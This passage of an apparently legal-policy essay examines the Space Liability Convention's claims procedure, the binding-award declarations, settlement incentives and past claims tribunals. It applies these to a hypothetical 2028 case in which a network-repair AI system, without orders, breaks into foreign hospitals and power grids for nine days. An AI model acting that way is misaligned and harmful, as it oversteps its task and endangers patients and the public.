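Several governments that wanted binding awards in 1971 later joined without accepting them. France had argued for compulsory arbitration but made no declaration accepting awards as binding when it joined in 1975. It had withdrawn its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction the year before, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests, and may have become less willing to accept binding rulings. Iran and Japan abstained in 1971 partly because they thought the settlement procedure was too weak, but neither has made a declaration. Canada and Sweden, the other two states that abstained, have both made one.

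Because declarations are reciprocal, a major launching power has little reason to make one. If the United States made a declaration, Canada and Austria could obtain binding awards against it, and it could obtain binding awards against them. But American debris is much more likely to land in Canada than the reverse, so the United States would take on most of the new risk. A country that rarely launches takes on little risk by making a declaration and could one day benefit from it as a claimant. Its declaration would be most useful if the launching powers, which have the least reason to make one, did so too.

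A launching power might still benefit by showing confidence in its safety record and by knowing that a claimant who lost could not keep pressing for money. So far, none of the seven has found these benefits sufficient.

### New Zealand's open promise

New Zealand declared that it would accept the decisions of "any Claims Commission" established under Article XIV as binding. It did not ask the other state to accept the same obligation. This mattered little in 1974, but Rocket Lab now regularly launches satellites from New Zealand, and each launch makes New Zealand a launching State.

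Suppose a Rocket Lab stage damages a house in Chile, which has made no declaration. On one reading, New Zealand is bound by its promise, even though Chile is not. In December 1974, less than two months after New Zealand's declaration, the International Court of Justice held in the nuclear tests cases that France was legally bound by its one-sided public statements that it would stop atmospheric testing. If the same reasoning applies, New Zealand has accepted binding awards in claims by the other 86 parties that have made no declaration.

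New Zealand could reply that Article XIX requires the parties to have agreed, and that its declaration alone is only a standing offer. But Chile could accept that offer after the accident by declaring that it would treat this award as binding too. Either way, Chile has a good route to a binding award, provided that New Zealand does not withdraw its declaration first.

The open wording could hurt New Zealand as a claimant. If Russian debris fell there, New Zealand might have to accept a Commission's decision to reject its claim, but Russia would not have to pay if New Zealand won.

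### Reaching a launching power through its partner

The declarations can matter even when one of the launching States has not made one, because the claimant may demand the whole sum from any of them. If an American rocket carries a Canadian government satellite and a stage falls on Sweden, Canada is liable because it procured the launch. Sweden can claim the full amount from Canada, which has made a declaration, instead of from the United States, which has not, and obtain a binding award.

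Once Canada has paid, Article V lets it seek a share from the United States. Canada would be in a weaker position than Sweden, since the United States has not accepted binding awards. It could protect itself by agreeing with the United States before the launch on how to divide the cost, which Article V also permits. A state that has declared it will accept binding awards has more reason to make such agreements, because a claimant will prefer to pursue the partner whose duty to pay is more certain.

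The European Space Agency has accepted the Convention, but Overheid.nl lists no declaration from it accepting the Commission's awards as binding. A state with a claim over one of the agency's launches must first approach the agency. It can turn to the agency's member states only if the agency fails, for six months, to pay a sum "agreed or determined to be due". It is unclear whether a recommendatory award determines that a sum is due. The member states could argue that it does not. The claimant could answer that Article XVIII requires the Commission to "determine" the compensation payable in every case, whether or not the award is binding. The claimant's reading fits the wording better, and it would stop the agency from shielding its members by ignoring an award.

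### How doubt about payment lowers a settlement

A simple model shows why the status of an award matters even if no Commission ever meets. A claimant who goes to a Commission can expect:

**chance of winning × chance of payment after a win × sum awarded − the claimant's costs**

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a claimant seeks 10 million dollars and has an 80 per cent chance of winning the full amount, and each side would spend 500,000 dollars on the case. Suppose too that the launching State would pay a binding award 95 per cent of the time and a recommendatory award 50 per cent of the time.

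| | Binding award | Recommendatory award |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | 7.6 million | 4.0 million |
| Least the claimant should accept in a settlement | 7.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Most the launching State should offer | 8.1 million | 4.5 million |
| Midpoint | 7.6 million | 4.0 million |

The least the claimant will accept is the expected payment minus its costs. The most the launching State will pay is the expected payment plus its own costs, which a settlement would save. If they settle at the midpoint, the claimant gets 3.6 million dollars less when the award would be only a recommendation, even though its evidence and its chance of winning are the same. Each further drop of ten percentage points in the chance of payment lowers the settlement by another 800,000 dollars.

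The effect is worse for small claims. With the same odds and costs, a claimant seeking 1 million dollars can expect to gain 260,000 dollars if the award is binding and to lose 100,000 dollars if it is only a recommendation. The claimant would not go to a Commission for a recommendation, and a launching State that knew this could offer almost nothing.

Doubt about payment can also make a settlement more likely. Suppose the claimant on the 10 million claim puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, and the launching State puts it at 50 per cent. If the chance of payment is 95 per cent, the claimant wants at least 8.05 million and the launching State will offer at most 5.25 million, so they cannot settle. If the chance of payment is only 25 per cent, both figures fall to 1.75 million and a settlement becomes barely possible. Weak awards could therefore lead to low settlements and leave the Commission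 unused. An observer who saw only the settlements might think the procedure was working well.

The model leaves out time and attitudes to risk. A poor country that needs money for hospitals may accept less than its minimum in the table to avoid a long wait. The result also depends heavily on the two payment probabilities, which nobody can measure because the Commission has never met. If launching States paid 80 per cent of binding awards and 60 per cent of recommendatory ones, the difference in the settlement would fall from 3.6 million to 1.6 million.

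### Reputation as a reason to pay

Launching States might well pay most recommendatory awards. Since the Commission publishes its awards, other governments would learn that a neutral chair, or a majority of three members, had found that the launching State owed money. A State that refused to pay might find it harder to get permission to track its rockets from foreign territory, to sell launches abroad or to collect compensation when it was the victim.

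Russia, then a great power, once paid compensation after an international commission issued a report that bound neither it nor Britain. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The two governments asked a commission of five admirals to investigate, and in February 1905 it found that the firing had been unjustified. Russia then paid about 65,000 pounds. But it had strong reasons to settle quickly, since it was losing one war and did not want another with Britain.

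Concern for reputation can substitute for a legal duty only up to a point. If a launching State values the harm to its reputation from refusing to pay at 20 million dollars, it has reason to pay an award of 10 million but not one of 500 million. Recommendatory awards should therefore work best for moderate losses and worst after a catastrophe, when the victims most need the money. A State may still be tempted to refuse a binding award, but refusing does it more harm. Failure to pay is then a separate breach of international law, and the claimant has a stronger legal basis for retaliating by suspending obligations of its own.

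### Binding judgments that went unpaid

Governments do not always obey binding rulings either. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 and ordered it to pay 843,947 pounds, worth about 2.4 million dollars at the time. Albania denied that the court had the power to set a sum and did not pay. The two countries settled only in 1992, after Albania's Communist government fell. Albania agreed to pay 2 million dollars, less than the original award even before adjusting for inflation.

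In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the same court ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours, and that it owed reparation. The United States, which had already stopped taking part in the case because it rejected the court's jurisdiction, vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which had better relations with Washington, dropped the case before the judges had fixed an amount. The United States never paid. It defied its duty to make reparation, but the court had not ordered it to pay a particular sum.

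These famous failures give too bleak a picture. In February 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about 379,000 dollars for environmental damage, related expenses and interest, and Nicaragua paid within five weeks. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars in five yearly instalments, and Uganda paid the first on time. A binding ruling probably raises the chance of payment, but a determined or powerful state can still refuse. Under the UN Charter, a state can ask the Security Council to act if its opponent ignores a judgment of the court, but this provision does not cover a Claims Commission award, even a binding one.

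Britain had other leverage over Albania, which helps explain why Albania eventually paid. Britain, the United States and France controlled gold that the Nazis had looted and that Albania claimed. Under the 1992 settlement, Britain agreed to the release of about 1.6 tonnes of gold to Albania.

According to Foster, Australia, France and Japan wanted to give claimants this kind of leverage during the space negotiations. They suggested making the return of a fallen space object conditional on compensation for the damage it had caused. The Soviet Union wanted a rule that a compensation claim could not justify seizing a foreign spacecraft. States adopted neither proposal. A claimant that finds a valuable piece of a satellite must therefore normally return it when the launching State asks, even if that State has refused to pay a recommendatory award.

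## Pressing an interstate claim after an AI disaster

When Canada claimed against the Soviet Union, it had a treaty that set out who was liable and offered a Claims Commission if talks failed. A government seeking compensation for harm caused by a foreign AI system would have no treaty rule on liability and no such commission.

In this hypothetical case, a company runs an AI system from data centres in one country, the host State. It built the system to find and repair faults in computer networks. On 1 March 2028 the system starts breaking into networks abroad, though nobody told it to, and for nine days it disables hospitals and power grids in three other countries. Patients die, power surges wreck transformers, and thousands of businesses close. The table gives invented figures for the losses by type, in millions of dollars.

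| Loss | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | 300 | 150 | 20 |
| Damaged equipment and other property | 500 | 200 | 6 |
| Government emergency costs | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Lost business without physical damage | 2,800 | 450 | 10 |
| Total | 4,000 | 900 | 40 |

State A is a close ally of the host State. The host keeps troops in State A, whose hospitals and banks depend on the host's AI models. State B trades little with the host and buys its AI elsewhere. State C is small and poor, owes the host money and gets the host's AI services at a discount.

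### No AI treaty to claim under

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the one the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, which countries outside Europe can also join. Article 14 requires each party to provide effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI, but only as far as its existing international obligations demand. A patient might therefore be able to complain to the authorities, but her government gets no right to compensation from another state. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose, so neither can force the other before a tribunal. The treaty also does not cover national defence.

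The Council of Europe's AI convention has not entered into force, because that takes five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one, by the European Union in May 2026. The United States has signed without ratifying, and China is not listed.

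In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes its purposes as wider access to AI, closer cooperation and a joint response to AI risks. None of the functions he lists involves compensating injured states, and the organisation will deal only with civilian AI. He also found that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

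Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the existing AI agreements and standards are too narrow, too exclusive or impossible to enforce. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that work on responsible AI has focused mostly on preventing harm and much less on who should pay afterwards, especially across borders.

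### The duty to take reasonable care

The three states would therefore have to rely on general international law. If a government agency in the host State had run the system, the agency's conduct would count as the state's own. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, points out that this holds even when officials exceed their orders. But a private company ran the system, and general international law has no equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The host State is responsible only if it failed to exercise due diligence, that is, to take reasonable measures to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states.

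UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the duty to a 1928 arbitration. The best-known version comes from the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A state breaches the duty only if it knew of the danger and had a real chance to prevent or reduce the harm. A danger coming from its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew.

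In July 2025 the court gave a much fuller account in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. Caroline Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, finds that states' duty to regulate private companies is a theme throughout the opinion. A state must pass laws, set up procedures to enforce them and monitor whether they work. It must seek the scientific information it needs to judge a risk, and do more as the possible harm becomes more likely or more serious. A state that fails to regulate its companies' emissions may itself be breaking international law.

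State A's lawyers would want to apply all of this to AI. The host State is rich and technically advanced, and the court expects more of states with greater capabilities. The court also agreed with an earlier opinion that a state fails to meet its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". That would cover published warnings that AI agents might break into networks.

The host State would answer that the court was interpreting environmental law. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen warns against applying the opinion's demands to cyberspace, where states have not agreed on how due diligence applies. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, recognised a much smaller duty. So did a UN group of government experts, which in 2015 adopted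 a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, and in 2021 added that states do not have to monitor everything on their networks.

The two approaches would lead to different results in the hypothetical case:

| | Climate opinion applied to AI | Existing approach to cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| What the host State must know | It must look for risks and act on plausible signs of them | It must be aware of the harmful activity, or another state must have notified it |
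| What it must do beforehand | Regulate AI companies and enforce the rules | Little, since it has no general duty to monitor |
| What it must do during the nine days | Use all reasonable means to stop the system | Take reasonable and feasible steps once it knows |
| When it breaks the duty | It ignored warnings or never regulated | It knew of the blackouts' source and did too little |

The host State can also argue more narrowly from the wording of the UN norm, which concerns "internationally wrongful" acts. International law applies mostly to States, so a malfunction in a private system may not be a wrongful act.

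The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. In 2025 it took up due diligence as a separate topic, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, delivered a first report in April 2026. According to UNIDIR, she proposes to identify elements common to all fields, possibly including digital technology. But the Commission works slowly. It put liability for lawful but harmful activities on its agenda in 1978, and did not finish its articles on preventing cross-border harm until 2001 or its principles on sharing the losses until 2006.

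That earlier project also shows how reluctant governments are to pay for accidents they did not cause. Pemmaraju, the special rapporteur who completed it, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that his predecessor, Julio Barbosa, first wanted the state where an activity took place to be strictly liable. Others objected that the activity was lawful. Barbosa then proposed that the operator should pay regardless of fault, and the state only if it had failed in its duty of care.

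Developing countries had a further objection, with the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster in mind. The American company Union Carbide controlled the plant, and India had little means of judging its risks. Yet if the gas had drifted over a border, India would have been the state of origin. A country that rents out data centres to foreign AI companies could make the same objection, because it may supply the land and electricity for a system that only engineers abroad understand.

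*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) takes the most demanding view of what states owe each other over AI. It argues that states are obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against grave threats. The paper accepts that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Its argument would help State A show that the host should have acted before anyone had proof of danger. It would help less in getting paid, because the duty concerns extinction and a nine-day blackout is a far smaller harm.

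### Proving breach and causation

Under the due diligence route, the claimants would have to prove that the host government wrongfully failed to control the company. They would have a good case under the climate opinion if the company had told the host's regulator six months earlier that the same system had broken out of a test network, and the regulator had done nothing. They would have an arguable case if the host had no AI safety law. But if the host had licensed and inspected the company, and ordered a shutdown within hours of learning what was happening, it probably would have met its duty. The three states would then bear the whole 4.94 billion dollars.

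Most of the evidence would be in the host State. In *Corfu Channel*, the court let a State rely more freely on inference when its opponent controls the territory where the evidence is. This rule would help claimants, but a tribunal could hardly infer the contents of a warning they do not know about.

They must next show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrong and the loss, in the court's words as quoted by Foster. This means showing that the system caused the blackouts and that proper regulation would probably have prevented them. The second point is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened in March 2028 with a better regulator.

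Marques discusses causation for AI systems that states use in cyber operations. He separates the factual test, whether the harm would have happened anyway, from the legal test, whether the harm was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. He argues that a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to a system's opacity or to well-known ways of tampering with it, such as corrupting its training data, and that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break the chain of causation. This reasoning partly applies to private systems, since a regulator can also foresee known weaknesses, but a regulator that never inspected a system is less directly connected to the harm than an army that deployed it.

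A claimant that proves the basic causal connection may get some money even if it cannot prove the exact loss. Caroline Foster notes that the court has occasionally awarded a "global sum", a single figure reached without calculating each item. It did so when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars, roughly 2.5 per cent of the 13 billion claimed. At the same rate, State A would receive 100 million dollars, State B 22.5 million and State C 1 million. One case is not enough to predict other awards, but it shows how far an award can fall below the sum claimed.

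A claim would be more complicated if there were two host States, for example if a company in one country developed the model and a company in another ran it. A court might divide responsibility between the two governments. If only one of them were before the International Court of Justice, the Court might refuse to hear the case, because it will not decide a dispute that requires it to rule on an absent State's legal interests.

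### Finding a court

Each of the three governments could claim directly for its own losses, such as damage to public hospitals. The local remedies rule could apply to claims on behalf of private patients and companies, because no treaty waives it for AI harm. Patients who had never dealt with the company could probably rely on the exception for people with no relevant connection to the host State. A private hospital that had bought the company's services probably could not use that exception, and might have to spend years in the host State's courts before its government could bring a claim.

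Even then, no international court could automatically hear the case if the host were the United States or China. The International Court of Justice needs both sides' consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given such acceptance. A narrower treaty might give the court jurisdiction over some part of the dispute, but no treaty does so specifically for AI accidents.

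The three states could campaign for the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI harm from the International Court of Justice, as Vanuatu did on climate change. The request would need enough votes in the Assembly but not the host state's consent. The court could then clarify what due diligence requires of states that host AI companies, though its opinion would not bind the host or determine what it owed.

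### The same disaster under a copied space treaty

Suppose instead that all four states had joined an AI liability treaty before 2028, and that it copied the Liability Convention word for word, except that "AI system" replaced "space object" and "host State" replaced "launching State". Some predictions about the treaty follow from its text. Others can draw on Canada's claim over Cosmos 954, a single case about a very different accident, and the rest are conjecture.

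Liability under the text is absolute because the system did its harm on the ground. This gives the claimants a large advantage, since they don't have to argue about due diligence. A host with excellent regulation owes as much as a host with none. The claimants still have to prove that the system caused the blackouts.

The text would also let the host State plead gross negligence on the claimant's side. This defence hardly matters in space law, because a farmer can do almost nothing to make a rocket stage hit her barn. In an AI disaster, however, a hospital that was harmed may have ignored security updates for ten years. This is conjecture, but the host would probably investigate every hospital and power company on the list, since the sums at stake would justify the effort. It would have to prove gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness, in each case.

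The copied definition of a host State would often cover more than one country. A claimant could demand the full sum from any of them, whether the state where the model was developed, the state where the company ran it or a state that commissioned it. State A might prefer to claim against a state with a minor role rather than against its ally, although that state would then ask the ally to contribute.

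### Which governments would claim

The text does not require any of the three governments to bring a claim. Their losses suggest that State A would lead, but their dependence on the host suggests that it would not.

| | Prediction | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Seeks a quiet settlement and avoids a formal claim | It needs the host's troops and AI models | Conjecture |
| State B | Presents a claim | It has a large loss and little to fear from the host | Cosmos 954, where Canada claimed against a Cold War rival |
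| State C | Does not claim alone, but may follow State B | The host could call in its debts or raise the price of AI services | Conjecture |

Dependence on another state's technology could deter claims more strongly in AI than it does in space law. A country can usually do without another country's rockets for a few years, but it would struggle to do without the models that run its hospitals and banks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) looked at the statements governments made at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in July 2026 with participants from nearly 170 states. The governments disagreed about human rights and basic principles of governance, but universal access to AI technology was a recurring theme. A government asking for access has a reason not to sue the supplier, even if the supplier never threatens it.

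The size of State A's loss could outweigh this. Four billion dollars in damage and several hundred deaths would put its ministers under heavy public pressure, and they might fear their own voters more than their ally. Canada's case isn't comparable, because nobody was hurt and the sum was small. State A's government might also threaten a formal claim to get a better private settlement.

If State A did not present a claim, no other government could present one for most of the victims, because they are State A's nationals, live there and were hurt there.

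### Losses and people outside the treaty

If Perry is right that the definition of damage leaves out purely economic losses, it would exclude most of State A's loss. The emergency costs would raise the same dispute as the costs of Canada's search for radioactive debris. The UN's 1992 principles allow compensation for clean-up costs, but they deal with nuclear power in space and would not automatically apply to AI.

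| Millions of dollars | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 4,000 | 900 | 40 |
| Clearly within the definition | 800 | 350 | 26 |
| With emergency costs added | 1,200 | 450 | 30 |
| Largest share of the loss it could claim | 30% | 50% | 75% |

If State B were the only claimant, the host would face a demand for at most 450 million dollars after a disaster that cost 4.94 billion.

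These figures also depend on whether data count as property. If the system scrambled a hospital's patient records without damaging any machines, it would be unclear from the copied text whether the hospital had lost anything the treaty covers. The question does not arise when a satellite falls, but it could decide a large part of the claim after an AI disaster.

Under the text, the host's own citizens would have no claim, and that would include its soldiers in State A.

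The exclusion of foreigners who take part in the system's operation would be harder to apply, because the host might argue that a user, such as a hospital technician in State A who gave the system instructions, was helping to operate it. We can only guess how a tribunal would rule, but it would probably reject this argument for ordinary users, since accepting it would exclude many of the people the treaty is meant to protect. It might accept the argument for technicians who supervised the system.

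### When the one-year clock starts

The one-year limit suits AI disasters better than it first appears, because the year starts only once a government knows, or should have found out, which state is liable. The two sides could still dispute that date. Suppose State A learns the source in stages:

| Date | Event | Deadline if the year starts here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2028 | A private security firm names the company | 1 June 2029 |
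| 1 November 2028 | State A's intelligence agency secretly reaches the same view | 1 November 2029 |
| 1 February 2030 | The company admits it and publishes its records | 1 February 2031 |

The host State would argue for the first date. State A could reply that a diligent government does not accuse an ally because of one firm's report, but waiting would be risky. The safe course is to claim by June 2029 and add evidence later. The text does not specify whether a government that accused the wrong State can redirect its claim to another after the deadline.

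Canada did not have to prove whose debris had landed on its territory, because the Soviet Union admitted that the debris was its own. An AI system leaves no such physical evidence of where it came from. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models. An attack of this kind might involve a model from one country, an attacker in a second and rented computers in a third. Investigators could trace the computers and still not know whose model had chosen the targets.

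Because the hypothetical system acted without orders, no attacker would be hiding its origin, which could make it easier to trace. But the company might not recognise its own system's behaviour at first, or might hope that nobody else would recognise it.

If State A filed a complete claim on 1 June 2029 and everyone used all the time allowed, the year of talks would end in June 2030 and a Claims Commission would give its award by December 2031, 45 months after the blackouts.

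### Thousands of lawsuits in the host's courts

A rich and identifiable company would very likely attract lawsuits from patients, hospitals and the insurers that had paid them. The copied Article XI would prevent a government from presenting a treaty claim for the same damage while those cases were under way.

Suppose private victims and insurers sue in the host State over 600 million of the 800 million dollars that clearly falls within State A's treaty claim. State A can still present the other 200 million, plus its disputed emergency costs. If the lawsuits are still running when State A's one-year claim period ends, it loses the treaty claim for the 600 million, because the treaty does not suspend the deadline during a lawsuit. Suing is sensible for each victim, but together the lawsuits could eliminate most of their government's claim.

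Class actions could make this worse. In the United States, one person can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and in many such cases people belong to the class unless they opt out. A lawyer might file for all the patients in State A within days of the blackouts, long before its government had added up the losses. The text does not settle whether a claim is then already "being pursued" for patients who have never heard of the case. The host could argue that it is, and State A would answer that the claim does not belong to those patients until the court approves the class.

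The claims could also bankrupt the company. Bankruptcy cases can take years, and the victims might count as pursuing their claims throughout. They could end up with a few cents on the dollar from the company and no treaty claim against the state.

State A could reduce these risks by presenting a claim with estimated figures before most of the lawsuits began. It could also ask its hospitals and insurers to wait. They might refuse, particularly if they expected their government to settle cheaply with its ally.

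The lawsuits would have one benefit, because an American court can order a company to hand over internal documents and a Claims Commission has no express power to do so. If some victims sued and others left their claims to the government, records from the lawsuits could help prove causation in the treaty claim.

Cosmos 954 offers no guidance on any of this, because Canada claimed only for costs that its own government had paid.

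### A Commission and its recommendation

If talks failed, the text would let any claimant demand a Claims Commission, even if the host State refused to take part. If States A, B and C joined their cases, they would have to jointly choose one member, and an ally of the host might not agree with a country that distrusts it.

This is conjecture, but the award would probably be only a recommendation, because a major AI host state would have the same reason as the main launching powers not to declare that it accepts awards as binding.

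A recommendatory award would still give the claimants an independent finding that the system caused the blackouts and a calculation of what each state was owed, which they cannot get from the host today. The host's legislature would have a definite sum to vote on, and the victims' governments would find it harder to accept a token payment. But the host would still offer less during the talks than it would under a binding procedure.

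A host concerned about its reputation would be more likely to pay State C's 30 million dollars than State A's 1.2 billion, though this too is conjecture. If each state settled for half of its largest possible claim, as Canada roughly did, State A would get 600 million, State B 225 million and State C 15 million. Together they would get 840 million, or 17 per cent of the losses. But Canada's settlement is poor evidence of what a host would pay when the sum is 200 times larger.

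### Reasons the claims might do better

Absolute liability could make State A more willing to claim, because it would not have to accuse its ally of breaking international law. The claimants would also not have to explain why the system behaved as it did, which even its makers may be unable to do. They would need the company's records only to show that the system caused the damage.

Public awards might also put more pressure on an AI host than on a launching State. AI companies sell to hospitals, banks and governments all over the world, and those customers would want to know whether anyone would compensate them after a disaster. Few people choose a satellite company by its government's record of paying for debris. An AI host that refused to pay could therefore hurt its own exporters. However, a host might fear that paying would help people suing its companies. It could then settle without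 admitting liability, as the Soviet Union did in 1981.

Both of these effects would be stronger if many states were injured at once. The host could threaten to withdraw State C's discount if State C claimed alone, but it could not cut off thirty customers without damaging its own industry. Vanuatu and other island states worked together in this way when they led the campaign that produced the climate opinion, although none of them could have put much pressure on a large polluter alone. In the hypothetical case, State B could present its claim first so that State C would not have to act alone.

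The host's best reply would be to divide the claimants. It could offer State A a quick payment and several years of cheap access to its models to stay out of the case. State A would have good reason to accept, and States B and C would have to continue without the claimant that suffered four-fifths of the loss.

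## Claims bodies that have paid, and what an AI treaty could copy

Even if an AI treaty had copied the space treaty word for word, the three governments in the AI example would probably have received only a recommendation, with no way to collect on it. Two other claims bodies, one set up after the Iranian hostage crisis and the other after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, have secured about $55 billion for claimants. In both cases, the debtor had lost control of some of its money before the first award.

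### Iran's frozen assets

In November 1979, Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and the United States froze about 12 billion dollars of Iranian government assets. American companies that had lost contracts and property in the Iranian revolution were suing Iran in American courts. The two governments settled both disputes in the Algiers Accords of January 1981. Iran released the last 52 hostages, the United States unfroze the assets, and both sides sent the companies' claims to a new body in The Hague, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal.

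Each government chose three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. If they could not agree, an outside authority would choose. Americans with claims of $250,000 or more presented them in their own names, and the US government presented the smaller ones. The awards were final and binding. The Accords also closed American courts to the same claims, so claimants did not have to choose one route at the risk of losing the other, as a victim of space debris may have to.

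One billion dollars of the assets went into a security account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, to pay awards to Americans. Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below 500 million. Iran stopped in the 1990s, and the tribunal later ruled that it had broken its promise, but by then the account had paid most of the successful claimants. American claimants have received more than 2.5 billion dollars in all, including 105 million that Iran paid in 1990 to settle more than 2,000 small claims at once.

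Iran had no account from which to collect its awards against American companies. When the tribunal ordered the company Gould to pay Iran's defence ministry, the ministry had to sue in the United States to collect. In 1992 an American appeals court refused to enforce another award, against the engine maker Avco, because it thought the tribunal had not given Avco a fair chance to present its case. Six years later the tribunal held that this refusal had violated the Accords and ordered the United States to pay about 5 million dollars. Awards to both sides were equally binding, but only the Americans could collect from an account, which makes this about as close as the subject comes to an experiment on the value of setting money aside.

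The hostages got nothing from the tribunal. The Accords barred them from suing Iran over their captivity, and Congress did not create a compensation fund for them until 2015.

### Iraq's oil

In April 1991, after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss from its invasion, including environmental damage. The Council created the UN Compensation Commission to decide the claims and gave it a share of Iraq's oil export revenue, initially 30 per cent. Iraq accepted these terms along with the ceasefire. It was in no position to refuse, because UN sanctions stopped it from exporting oil without the Council's permission.

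Governments filed in bulk for their citizens and companies as well as for themselves. UN agencies filed for Palestinians and others who had no government to represent them, a group that Article VIII of the Liability Convention only partly protects. Governments could keep a small processing fee, but had to report how they distributed the rest and return whatever they could not deliver. These rules were meant to stop governments from keeping the money, as general international law lets them do.

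The Commission received about 2.7 million claims, too many to hear one by one. It offered people who had fled Iraq or Kuwait a fixed 2,500 dollars each, or 4,000 if they gave up any other claim. Staff checked these claims by computer against travel records. For larger individual losses, they examined samples and used statistics to value the rest. Panels studied the big corporate and government claims separately. The Commission gave individuals priority for payment.

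By January 2022, when it made its last payment, the Commission had paid about 1.5 million claimants 52.4 billion dollars, or 15 per cent of the 352.5 billion they had asked for. Iraq, though defeated and under sanctions, had held up most payments for more than five years by refusing to sell oil on the UN's terms. For the first few years the Commission could pay only a handful of urgent claims, and regular oil exports did not resume until December 1996.

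Iraq had limited rights to contest the claims, and ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in the invasion, bore the cost for three decades. A powerful host State would not accept such terms, and the Security Council could not impose them on the United States or China, since both have a veto.

### A register without a fund

Frozen Russian assets could be used to compensate Ukrainian claimants, but no payments have been made so far. In 2023 a group of states set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine within the Council of Europe to record losses from Russia's invasion. People, companies and the Ukrainian state file claims online. The Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* reports 195,000 claims by 30 September 2026, when the last of 43 categories opened. The register had recorded about 65,000 and was still reviewing the others.

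An International Claims Commission for Ukraine, rather than the register, will decide what claimants should receive. Just Security (2026) describes the commission as an independent administrative body. Its founding treaty opened for signature in December 2025 and needs 25 ratifications and enough funding before the commission can start work. According to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026), 40 countries and the European Union had signed by 1 October 2026, but just nine countries and the EU had ratified. About ten more countries have told Ukraine that they will ratify soon, which would still leave the treaty about five short. In late November, the Council of Europe's *Secretary General in Ukraine* still described the accountability mechanism as something the organisation was building.

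The last planned step is a compensation fund, and nobody has settled where its money will come from. The obvious source is the more than 200 billion euros of Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. A plan to use them to finance Ukraine collapsed last winter when Belgium, which holds most of the money, blocked it, according to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026). Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked for new talks in August 2026. A month later there had been little progress, according to Powers's *Unfreezing Europe's Russian assets debate* (2026). The EU has instead considered lending against a future settlement. In November the European Commission's president proposed a loan of 45 billion euros that Ukraine would repay only after Russia had paid compensation, according to EconoTimes' *EU's Proposed €45 Billion Loan Would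 Tie Ukraine Repayment to Russian Reparations* (2026).

*War compensations for Ukrainians* (Naiduk, 2026) reported in September that Ukrainians affected by the war had not received any compensation. ZMINA quotes Ukraine's representative at the Council of Europe, who warned that trust in the system would not grow until people saw a first payment.

| | Who can claim | Do awards bind? | Source of the money | Claims dealt with | Paid to claimants |
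|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | People and companies themselves; governments for small claims | Yes | Frozen Iranian assets, for awards to Americans | About 3,900, many by settlement | More than 2.5 billion dollars to Americans |
| UN Compensation Commission | Governments, and UN agencies for people without one | Yes, by order of the Security Council | A share of Iraq's oil exports | About 2.7 million | 52.4 billion dollars |
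| Claims commission for Ukraine | People, companies and the Ukrainian state, through the register | Not on Russia, which has not joined | Undecided | None; the commission does not exist yet | Nothing |
| Claims Commission under the Liability Convention | States | Only if both states agree | The launching State's budget | None | Nothing |

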